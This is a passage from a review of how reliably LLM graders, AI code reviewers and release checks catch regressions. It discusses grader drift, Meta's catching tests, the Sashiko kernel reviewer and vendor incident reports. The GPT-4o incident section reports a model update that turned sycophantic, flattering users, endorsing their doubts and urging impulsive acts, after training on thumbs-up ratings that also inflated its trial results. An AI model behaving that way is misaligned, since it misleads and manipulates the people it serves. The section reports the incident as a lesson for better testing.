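For *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve graders, including five pairs of older and newer models, each scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Update | Change in average score | Weighted kappa with human scores | Correlation with human scores |
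|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts in the average were larger than chance would produce. Agreement with people rose in two pairs, fell in two and was unclear for Llama. This refuted Sunkavalli's prediction that agreement would stay the same while the average moved, which would have made the shifts hard to notice.

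Correlation doesn't depend on how strict a grader is overall, and it stayed level or rose slightly in every pair. So Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays about as well as Sonnet 4.5, and its lower kappa probably comes mostly from stricter marking. A team that only needs a ranking could reasonably accept the update, but a school that compares this year's average with last year's would see the average for unchanged essays fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

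The human scores are a rough standard because they come from essay-correction websites and each essay has only one set. This affects the agreement figures but not the shifts between versions. All the models ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may have contributed to those shifts.

When both versions of the grader scored the same 20 essays, a statistical test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Correcting each version's scores against 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points either way in 95% of simulated cases.

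### Are newer graders simply better?

A shift may not be a problem if the newer version is right, and newer models are generally more capable. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested whether newer versions match human ratings more often, using six model families. The graders rated how relevant a passage is to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often the rating exactly matched a human one. One of the two fixed prompts asks for a rating directly, and the other has the model check the passage against a list of questions first. These are some of the results for the 2019 test collection.

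| Update | Exact matches, direct prompt | Exact matches, question list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 39.0% to 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 3 8B | 58.1% to 42.8% | 47.9% to 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 | 46.8% to 54.1% | 52.1% to 52.7% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0% to 35.9% | 14.1% to 31.1% |

Across both prompts and two test collections, the newer of two consecutive versions matched people more often in roughly two-thirds of comparisons. This gives the reply some support, but a one-in-three chance of a decline is too high to update the grader without checking. In the GPT row, one update helped with one prompt and hurt with the other.

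Averages hide individual losses here too. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini was wrong on 28% of all passages. Yu and colleagues describe the 28% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct ratings, but exact matches fell by more than 20 percentage points, which is possible only if it is a share of all passages. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost nearly half of GPT-4o Mini's correct ratings. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite improved overall but lost correct ratings on 5.7% of passages. Closely spaced releases were steadier, with a loss of 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8.

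Some of these losses resemble the Mistral failure. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash sort 6,854 losses from the Gemini Flash family under the question-list prompt. It classified 18% of them as cases where the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the models under study, and the researchers checked only 50 of its classifications by hand, across both prompts.

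*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four sets of human-labelled judgments. Of the 18 steps tested from one model to the next, only two brought a statistically reliable gain in accuracy. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) to the next size up. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Neighbouring MiniMax releases never differed in accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. The largest Qwen3 beat the smallest on two datasets but scored slightly lower on the other two, within the margin of error.

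Scores from two versions of a grader may not be comparable even when the new version is more accurate. Nova 2 Lite agreed with people much better than Nova Lite, but it also gave scores 125 points higher. If a school switched from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite between two batches of essays, and the second batch were 50 points worse, the scores would still rise by 75 points. Of the six graders that Zhang and Yang tested, Gemma 4 followed the human reviewers' ratings most closely, yet it was the one that reordered proposals by quality. The simplest remedy is to keep the old outputs and have the new grader score them too. The same grader then scores both the old and new outputs, though it may still be more accurate on one set than the other, as Fiedler found with Gemma and Qwen.

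### Asking the same grader several times

Running a grader several times and taking a majority vote helps little when the extra runs mostly repeat the first one's mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors in repeated runs on LLMBar and found 0.94 to 0.97 for a Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for a MiniMax model. By the formula for correlated graders given earlier, five runs are worth about 1.0 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 or 1.4 for MiniMax.

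With the smallest Qwen3, accuracy on LLMBar went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. Comparing each theory's predictions with the results of all the juries is a better test. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that used the measured correlation.

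Sunkavalli similarly found that one or two runs were enough for a stable essay score, but a stable score can still be wrong. Even with three runs averaged, the best grader agreed with trained human raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other on only one of four sets of English essays.

Varying the prompt does not reliably remove shared errors, and neither does mixing graders from several suppliers. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors also persisted across prompt styles and training seeds. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a cheaper kind of grader had made with high confidence, and three language models each repeated at least 80 of them. Some of these may not be errors, because the raters were unanimous on only 10 of the 72 cases that several people had rated.

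### Telling a worse product from a changed grader

Rescoring old outputs works when a team knows that the grader has changed. A supplier can also change a model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a method for finding out while the product is in use:

1. A cheap grader scores every new answer, and a stronger one scores a random 30%. The strong scores correct the cheap ones, as in prediction-powered inference. A product monitor raises an alarm when quality on any topic falls clearly below its earlier level.
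2. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside an anchor set of 200 answers with human scores and records the strong grader's average gap from those scores.
3. After every fifth new answer, the current strong grader rescores one anchor, chosen at random.
4. A grader monitor raises an alarm if the gap has moved in either direction.
5. If the grader monitor raises an alarm before the product monitor does, or within 300 answers after it, the verdict is "grader". If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "product".

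The method works because the anchors and their human scores are fixed. A worse product can't affect them, so if the grader scores the anchors differently, the grader must have changed.

The grader monitor has to cope with constant checking. If a team repeats an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score, it will sooner or later get a false alarm. In Li's simulations this happened in 75% of streams of chatbot answers where nothing had changed. Li instead treats each rescoring as a bet that the grader has become harsher. The stake starts at 1, and each rescoring multiplies it by

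1 + λ × (*g*<sub>0</sub> − *g*)

Here *g* is the gap between the grader's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its average before monitoring is *g*<sub>0</sub>, and λ is the bet size. A second bet, with the sign reversed, detects a grader that has become more lenient. If the grader hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

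If the grader becomes harsher by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, *g* falls by 0.125. With λ at 1, the stake grows by about 12.5% per rescoring and passes 100 after about 40 rescorings, or 200 new answers. Li's method adjusts λ as it goes and needed a median of 120 answers for a change of this size.

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 stored items, with a change after the first 300. One dataset contained chatbot answers and the other contained summaries. The normal strong grader was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many of 60 streams got the verdict Li counts as correct.

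| What changed | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 58 |
| Product got worse | 41 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the grader | 60 | 50 |
| Grader got a stricter prompt | 57 | 60 |
| Stricter prompt and worse product | 53 | 60 |

The third row is an easy test of attribution because Gemini 3.5 Flash is more lenient, and a more lenient grader can't set off a product monitor that reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt lowers the scores, and with it the method still gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and all 120 streams of summaries.

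In half of those streams, however, the product had got worse too, and Li counts "grader" as correct because a changed grader makes the product's scores untrustworthy. A team that took "grader" to mean that the product was fine would miss all of those regressions. The method also detects changes in the grader better than changes in the product. When only the product got worse, it raised no alarm in 17 of 60 streams of chatbot answers.

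For 1,200 new answers, this set-up needs 200 human-scored anchors, 1,200 scores from the cheap grader and about 600 from the strong one, 240 of them on anchors. The total cost is about 64% of having the strong grader score everything. Using fewer anchors is risky. With 50 anchors and a rescoring every 20 answers, Li detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 4 of 60 streams of chatbot answers. With 150 anchors and a rescoring every eight answers, Li detected it in 37 of 60. Li changed both numbers together, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra human labels. In another test with the smaller set-up, the product monitor reacted to a harsher grader long before the grader monitor did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

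The method assumes that the human scores still reflect what the team wants. It also pools the anchors across topics, so a change in how the grader scores only one topic, such as programming, could go unnoticed for longer.

### What freezing a grader solves

A team can avoid version shift by freezing the grader's model, prompt and settings. Freezing the model alone is not enough, as the reworded Mistral prompt and Li's stricter one show. With all three frozen, scores from different months are on the same scale, apart from random variation between runs.

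A team can be sure that its grader will stay the same only if it runs the model itself. Suppliers offer dated versions of hosted models, but they can change the software that serves those versions, and they eventually withdraw them. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the essay study, after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it had scored the English ones.

*PromptOps* (2026) points out that even a frozen grader can come to agree less with people when users start asking for different things or the application's policies change. Li's anchors would not reveal this, because they are fixed too. Only new human labels on recent cases can reveal it, and rewriting the prompt to handle those cases may make the grader wrong on cases it used to judge correctly.

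Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, used answers from older, weaker models to train graders to pick the correct answer from a pair. On mathematics problems, every grader was less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers improved accuracy on them, so outdated training was at least part of the cause, though stronger models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. In regression testing, such a frozen grader would be least reliable on the new version's outputs, which are the ones that may contain regressions.

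## Results from systems in use

Companies and open-source projects already run language models on code changes as programmers submit them. In this setting, regressions occur at their natural, low rate, and engineers spend time on false alarms. Because of verification bias, in which people usually check only the changes that the systems flag, the number of regressions the systems miss is mostly unknown.

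### Tests that are meant to fail

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has written catching tests for Meta since September 2025. A catching test passes on the old version of the code and fails on the proposed one, so it can't be added to the code along with the change. Either the author fixes the change or someone discards the test. Most automatically written tests are what Meta's engineers call hardening tests, which pass at first and stay in the code to guard against later changes.

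Running it is expensive, so a model trained on past changes first selects the pull requests most likely to cause severe failures. The system then writes tests overnight, on spare computers, using two methods. The simpler one is called "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). It treats the change as a bug and has a language model write tests that distinguish the new code from the old. The other method takes account of what the author wanted:

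1. A language model reads the code, title and summary and infers the purpose of the change.
2. It lists ways in which an attempt to achieve that purpose could go wrong.
3. For each risk, the system makes a mutant, a copy of the old code with that mistake added.
4. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
5. It runs the test on the actual pull request. If the test fails there, the failure is a candidate bug.

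The idea is that a test that detects a likely mistake may also detect a similar one in the real change. Becker and colleagues compared both methods with existing tools for writing hardening tests.

| How the tests were made | Tests | Candidates | Share of pull requests with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of writing hardening tests | 13,001 | 29 | – |
| Hardening, any test that passes | 4,499 | 89 | 3.6% |
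| Hardening, must cover new lines | 1,440 | 14 | – |
| Hardening, based on mutants | 754 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 4.0% |
| Inferred purpose and risks | 811 | 52 | 7.9% |

These add up to the 22,126 tests in the paper's summary, but only 2,432 came from the two methods in daily use. More than half were a by-product that Meta stopped collecting in November 2025. Becker and colleagues report that the two methods produce about four times as many candidates per test as hardening tools. That is true of the two stricter hardening tools, but the methods produce only about twice as many as the least strict one.

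Inferring the purpose of a change nearly doubled the share of pull requests with a candidate. This agrees with the ORION experiments, where knowing a change's purpose helped mainly in writing the tests.

### Scoring the failures

Almost all the candidates are false alarms. Three scorers rate each candidate from −1 (very likely a false alarm) to 1 (very likely a bug).

Two of the scores come from language models, which receive the test, the error message and execution trace, the code change and its inferred purpose. For the first score, Llama 3.3 answers yes or no when asked whether the failure is unexpected, and the system computes the score from the probability of that answer. For the second, several models, including Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, rate the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low. The system converts these ratings to 1, 0 and −1 and takes the median. Each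 model also writes a short explanation for the engineers.

The third scorer is a set of fixed rules. Engineers wrote them after reading hundreds of failures and noticing the same patterns again and again. These patterns suggest a false alarm:

- The test runner or a web server broke down, so the failure has nothing to do with the change.
- The test used a faulty mock, a stand-in for another part of the system.
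- The test required a function to be called a certain number of times, or data to appear in a certain order, which programmers are free to change.
- The new code raised a "not implemented" error, which the author almost certainly put there as a placeholder.

Other patterns suggest a bug, such as a value switching from true to false or a list becoming empty when the code change didn't directly touch it. Any change in behaviour is suspicious if the author only meant to tidy the code or remove unused parts, as with the SciPy entropy function.

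Many of the false-alarm patterns are faults in the test or its environment, and recognising them often requires the execution trace. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), a laboratory study, shows how much harder the task is without one. Language models without special training struggled to identify flaky tests (tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code) and gave different answers when asked again. Some causes, such as a missing set-up step, can't be recognised without information about the code being tested.

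### How safe the 70% saving is

In October and November 2025, Meta's engineers examined 600 candidates by hand. One engineer assessed each candidate and at least one other checked the assessment. Among the candidates that the language models scored lowest, more than 98% were false alarms. Discarding this low-scoring group reduced the number of candidates people had to read by about 70%. Becker and colleagues say this lets the same people cover about four times as many candidates, though a 70% reduction works out to about 3.3 times as many.

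The 98% is less impressive than it sounds. If 8 of the 600 candidates were real bugs, a scorer that called every candidate a false alarm would be right 98.7% of the time. Becker and colleagues make the same point in a footnote and ask readers to focus on the 70% saving instead. But that saving is useful only if the discarded candidates contain few real bugs. Becker and colleagues believe none were lost, but their figures don't establish this. Discarding 70% of the 600 candidates removes 420, and a 2% error rate among those would mean about 8 lost bugs, as many as engineers confirmed in the whole trial.

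The hand labels are also uncertain. Becker and colleagues call the labelling process informal, and the engineers contacted a change's author only when a candidate looked promising. For the rest, the label "false alarm" reflects the judgement of engineers who hadn't written the change. The panel's cut-off is also unclear. The paper gives it as 0, but 0 means "medium" on the panel's scale, and an appendix describes 0 as "no information". Unless the stated cut-off is a mistake, the system discards cases about which the models were undecided.

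The scorers barely agreed on which of the 531 candidates were false alarms and which were bugs. For false alarms, kappa was −0.07 between the rules and either language-model score, slightly worse than chance, and 0.20 between the two language-model scores, even though Llama contributes to both. For bugs, kappa was 0.00 and −0.02 between the rules and the two language-model scores, and 0.12 between the language-model scores.

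Becker and colleagues think the scorers probably complement each other. They may be right, but one good scorer and two that are no better than chance would also disagree this much, so each scorer has to be tested against chance. To do this, Becker and colleagues compared changes that reviewers had accepted with changes that were abandoned, reverted or sent back. The table, calculated from their detailed results, shows how often each scorer rated a candidate as more likely a bug than not.

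| Scorer | Accepted changes | Rejected changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 8% | 16% |
| Llama's yes or no | 43% | 57% |
| Panel of models | 9% | 22% |

All three scorers flagged possible bugs more often in the rejected changes than in the accepted ones, so their results probably carry some information. However, authors had abandoned 77 of the 106 rejected changes, and people abandon changes for many reasons. Unfinished code might also fail tests in ways that look like bugs. Only one change had been reverted. The accepted changes may also contain bugs, and those are the bugs the system is supposed to find.

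The difference between accepted and rejected changes was also statistically significant in five of six comparisons with dodgy diff, but in only one of six with the method that infers the purpose, which finds more candidates. If nearly all candidates are false alarms, Llama's score is wrong about most of the 43% of candidates it suspects in accepted changes. None of the three scores looks reliable enough to determine whether a change should be accepted.

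### Forty-one questions to engineers

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team messaged 41 engineers about candidate bugs. Eight confirmed a real bug. Becker and colleagues analysed these eight and concluded that four would have caused severe failures in production. Two of the other four led to extra safeguards in the code, and in the last two cases the engineers abandoned their changes.

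Eight out of 41 is a precision of 19.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%. Half of the eight bugs were severe, compared with the 5–20% that Becker and colleagues consider typical. This fits the system's focus on risky changes, though eight bugs are too few to be sure. Engineers had chosen which candidates to ask about, so the 19.5% measures the scorers and the engineers together, and the scorers alone would probably have had lower precision.

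Harman and colleagues had suggested a minimum precision of 80%, but the Meta paper, which Harman co-wrote, reports "negligible" drag on engineers at a quarter of that level. False alarms took little time to handle because the team described the changed behaviour and asked whether it was expected, instead of sending a failing test to debug. For example, the team might tell an engineer that an expression used to be true and is now false. The engineer, who had just written the change, could usually recognise an intended effect at once. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took no more than a few minutes. They needed to look at the test only if the behaviour surprised them.

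If *p* is the precision and *t* the time needed to dismiss a false alarm, then

time spent on false alarms per real bug = *t* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At 19.5% precision, engineers review about four false alarms for each bug found. If each false alarm takes three minutes, they spend about 12 minutes per bug. Even at 2% precision they would spend about two and a half hours, a small amount of time for preventing a severe failure. But if each false alarm took half an hour, they would spend about two hours per bug even at 19.5% precision.

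Some questions do take that long. Becker and colleagues give the example of whether a reordering of some elements in a large data structure is expected. Their rules therefore give a higher score to candidates that an author could dismiss quickly. The score reflects both how likely a bug is and how little time the question takes to answer, much like the rule for when a case is worth reviewing.

The trial was small, and engineers who received such messages every day might become less patient or answer without thinking. An author who has misunderstood a requirement may also confirm that the wrong behaviour is expected. Nobody measured how many regressions the system missed, and ordinary code review continued alongside it. The trial therefore supports adding such a system to human review, but it didn't test replacing human review.

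Becker and colleagues hoped eventually to message authors automatically whenever a score was high enough. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) presented a "human-on-the-loop" version of the approach "at full scale". "Human-on-the-loop" usually means that people supervise an automated process and step in when necessary, rather than approving each step.

### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

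Sashiko is an AI reviewer that Gushchin and colleagues at Google built for changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers send these changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel review them. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that reviewing code has always limited the speed of large open-source projects more than writing it has. Google pays for Sashiko's computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the project.

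The Linux Foundation's documentation for Sashiko, *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages. In each of seven stages, a language model checks the patch for a different kind of problem, such as memory leaks, security flaws or code that doesn't match its description. The check against the description includes looking for undocumented side effects, which is close to what a regression classifier has to do. Later stages merge duplicates, look for reasons to dismiss each concern, estimate its severity and write an email.

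*Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) announced the system in March, when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs by having it review the changes that caused them, which kernel programmers usually name when they fix a bug. Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, up from just over 30% a couple of months before. Some of the rest, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to find by reading code.

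According to the documentation, Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, because human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. But the test set excludes every bug that reviewers caught, since those bugs never entered the kernel. Suppose the patches originally contained 3,000 bugs and reviewers caught 2,000. If Sashiko finds 53% of both groups, using it alone would leave 1,410 bugs, compared with the 1,000 left by reviewers alone. Using both would leave 470. The 3,000 is invented, but the example shows how Sashiko could find half of the bugs people miss and still be a poor replacement for them.

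### Disagreement over Sashiko's false alarms

Gushchin found false alarms much harder to measure than missed bugs. The documentation puts the false-alarm rate "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of the false alarms as a grey zone. Stoakes (2026), who helps maintain the kernel's memory management, estimated in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that about half of the comments on one series of patches were noise. He still called the tool "definitely useful" because it had found real bugs in his code.

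Another maintainer, Andrew Morton, wanted to require contributors of memory-management patches to respond to Sashiko's comments. Stoakes and others objected, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*. According to *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% for actual bugs, and Stoakes replied that this was the rate per review, not per comment.

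The 204 reviews in that analysis contained 466 findings, or 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contain at least one real bug and all reviews have about the same number of findings, then between 26% and 60% of the findings are real. The share of findings that are real matters to an author who has to answer every comment.

The same analysis sorted the findings by subject, using patterns in their wording. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned how the patch interacted with existing code, and 9% concerned older bugs that the author hadn't introduced. The findings about older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they made up 28% of the text on average. A finding about an older bug can be correct and useful, but it doesn't identify a regression in the patch. The analysis did not measure how many findings were correct.

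Sashiko's findings are poorly suited to deciding which patches people can skip. By April 2026, it had reported findings in 252 of the 406 sets of patches sent to the memory-management list. If people read every set with a finding, they would skip fewer than 40% of the sets, and the skipped ones could still contain bugs that Sashiko had missed. Gushchin considered copying in maintainers only when Sashiko reported a serious problem, and sending everything else to the patch's author alone. That would save maintainers more time, but it depends on Sashiko's severity estimates being right.

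### Convincing but wrong comments

In *False positive identification rate*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) warned about "overly convincing false positives", wrong review comments that persuade a developer to change correct code and introduce a bug. If this happened often enough, an AI reviewer that caught half of all bugs could still make the code worse.

Suppose developers fix every real bug the tool reports, and the bugs caused by its wrong comments are just as serious. At precision *p*, the new bugs cancel out the benefit when the share of wrong comments that cause a bug reaches *p*/(1 − *p*). That share is 100% at 50% precision, one in four at 20%, and about one in thirteen at 7%. The danger is therefore small if Stoakes's estimate is typical, but it grows quickly where real problems are rare.

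Another reader called the worry overblown because they had never seen Sashiko be wrong when it firmly recommended a fix. The reader found its less confident comments worse, but said they often pointed to code that was hard to read. However, calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, reported that Sashiko had identified a real error but suggested confusing solutions, "which I allowed to confuse me".

Developers also disagreed about how much ordinary false alarms matter. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) reported that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable, and pointed out that human reviewers also raise problems that turn out not to be real. pm215 (2026) replied that answering a person's mistaken question at least teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false alarms are "pure loss". These are the impressions of a few interested developers, and nobody has counted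 how often wrong comments lead to new bugs.

By October 2026, kernel developers were running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings, as Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. This should remove mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that the leading models share. Requiring several models to agree on a finding would also discard some reports of real bugs that only one model detected.

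### Counting what developers accept

Most other reports on AI reviewers count how often developers act on the comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and developers' responses to them in 239 GitHub projects. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports a one-week trial of a tool that looks for security faults. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure from the appliance maker Beko. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites one for AutoCommenter, which checks code against Google's written guidelines.

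| System | Outcome counted | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|
| iCodeReviewer, C and C++ code | Accepted | 84% |
| AI reviewer at Beko | Resolved | 73.8% |
| iCodeReviewer, Java code | Accepted | 71% |
| AutoCommenter at Google | Resolved (estimate) | about 40% |
| CodeRabbit | Accepted | 36.4% |

The tool's developers reported the iCodeReviewer figures, which come from the better of two production lines. The older tool on that line had acceptance rates of about 49% and 39%, so the improvement was large. But a week is too short to show whether engineers stay interested.

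The CodeRabbit study covers far more projects and reports worse results. Developers rejected 56.3% of CodeRabbit's comments and discussed another 7.3%. CodeRabbit commented more on whether code works than on how easy it is to maintain, but its comments about function were more likely to be invalid. Regressions are failures of function, so this is a bad sign for detecting them, although the study didn't count regressions separately.

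The researchers also trained models to predict which comments developers would reject, hoping to filter them out. The best model reached an F1 of 76%. If that score is for the rejected comments and the test data had the same share of them, labelling every comment "rejected" would score 72%. The best model may therefore be only slightly better than that baseline.

A review tool's prompt can also lead to unwanted comments. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experts assessed AI reviews of ten pieces of Ericsson's code. The prompt asked for a critical review that listed only things to improve, which pushes a model to find fault even with good code. The experts complained that some comments were irrelevant, too long or completely wrong.

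None of the rates in the table measures precision for regressions, because a comment about a misleading variable name counts as much as one about lost data. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* also distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem. A developer can close a discussion without changing anything. A wrong comment counts as a success if it persuades a developer to damage working code, and a correct bug report counts as a failure if nobody considers the bug worth fixing.

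Some researchers also use a language model to judge the outcome. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined more than 22,000 comments, many of them from 16 AI review tools, and used a language model to classify whether developers had addressed each one. The model's labels agreed well with human labels, but any remaining errors affect the measured success of the tools. For example, if the model tends to count any nearby edit as a response to the comment, every tool will look more useful than it is.

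## Incident reports of regressions that passed the checks

Some regressions pass all of a company's checks and reach its users. Companies occasionally publish reports on these incidents. The reports explain how particular checks failed but not how often checks fail, because companies rarely publish the regressions they catch. The same few reports could come from companies whose checks stop 75% of regressions or 99.9%. The reports also leave out regressions that nobody noticed, and each company is describing its own mistakes.

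### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

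The automated tests generally gave good results, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, discourages it. The company therefore had a test oracle for this behaviour but no test that used it. A grader could have applied the written rule to a sample of answers.

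The automated tests and the user trial had gone well, but OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the update. OpenAI released it because of the trial, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the tests and the trial more weight than its testers' unease. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, and if they usually did, their unease was a weak warning.

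The trial was also weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained this update partly to earn those ratings. A model trained that way would tend to do well in the trial whether or not its answers were better.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday, three days after the rollout began, could clearly see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

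Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the user trial looks good. It also promised fuller release notes. OpenAI hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so outsiders had little to compare the new behaviour with.

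OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If exactly one of the five was bad, anywhere from under 1% to about 70% of the updates that such a process releases could be bad. The other four may also have contained regressions that nobody reported.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

In August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The cause was not a new model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models:

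- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went astray.
- A configuration error sometimes made the models produce wildly unlikely text, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question.
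- New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip.

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks by engineers, and it releases changes to a small group first, but these measures did not stop the faults. The company's tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the report as quoted in Willison's *Anthropic*. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

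The small share of affected requests is enough to explain much of this. Suppose a misdirected request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points, far too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Even in the worst hour, it would rise by only 3.2 points. But a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and that user's failure rate would rise by the full 20 points.

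Users noticed the problem first, but their early complaints looked like normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Claude also runs on three kinds of hardware. The symptoms differed between them, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Anthropic began a proper investigation in late August. It corrected the routing of Sonnet 4 requests on September 4, 30 days after the fault began. The September 12 entry in Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the three causes and put remedies in place for each.

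In response, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and began running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also set out to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. These measures address how the faults were missed, since a benchmark run before release can't detect a fault that a later server change introduces.

### Three changes to Claude Code

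Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar report on its coding agent, Claude Code, titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Users had been complaining since early March 2026 that the agent had got worse. Anthropic attributed the problems to three separate changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the medium setting had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users complained that the agent felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 it reversed the change.

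Anthropic knew about the loss and accepted it, so strictly speaking this was not a regression. A classifier that compared the new behaviour with the stated purpose would have been right to label the change intended. Anthropic misjudged what users wanted, and the users were the best source for that.

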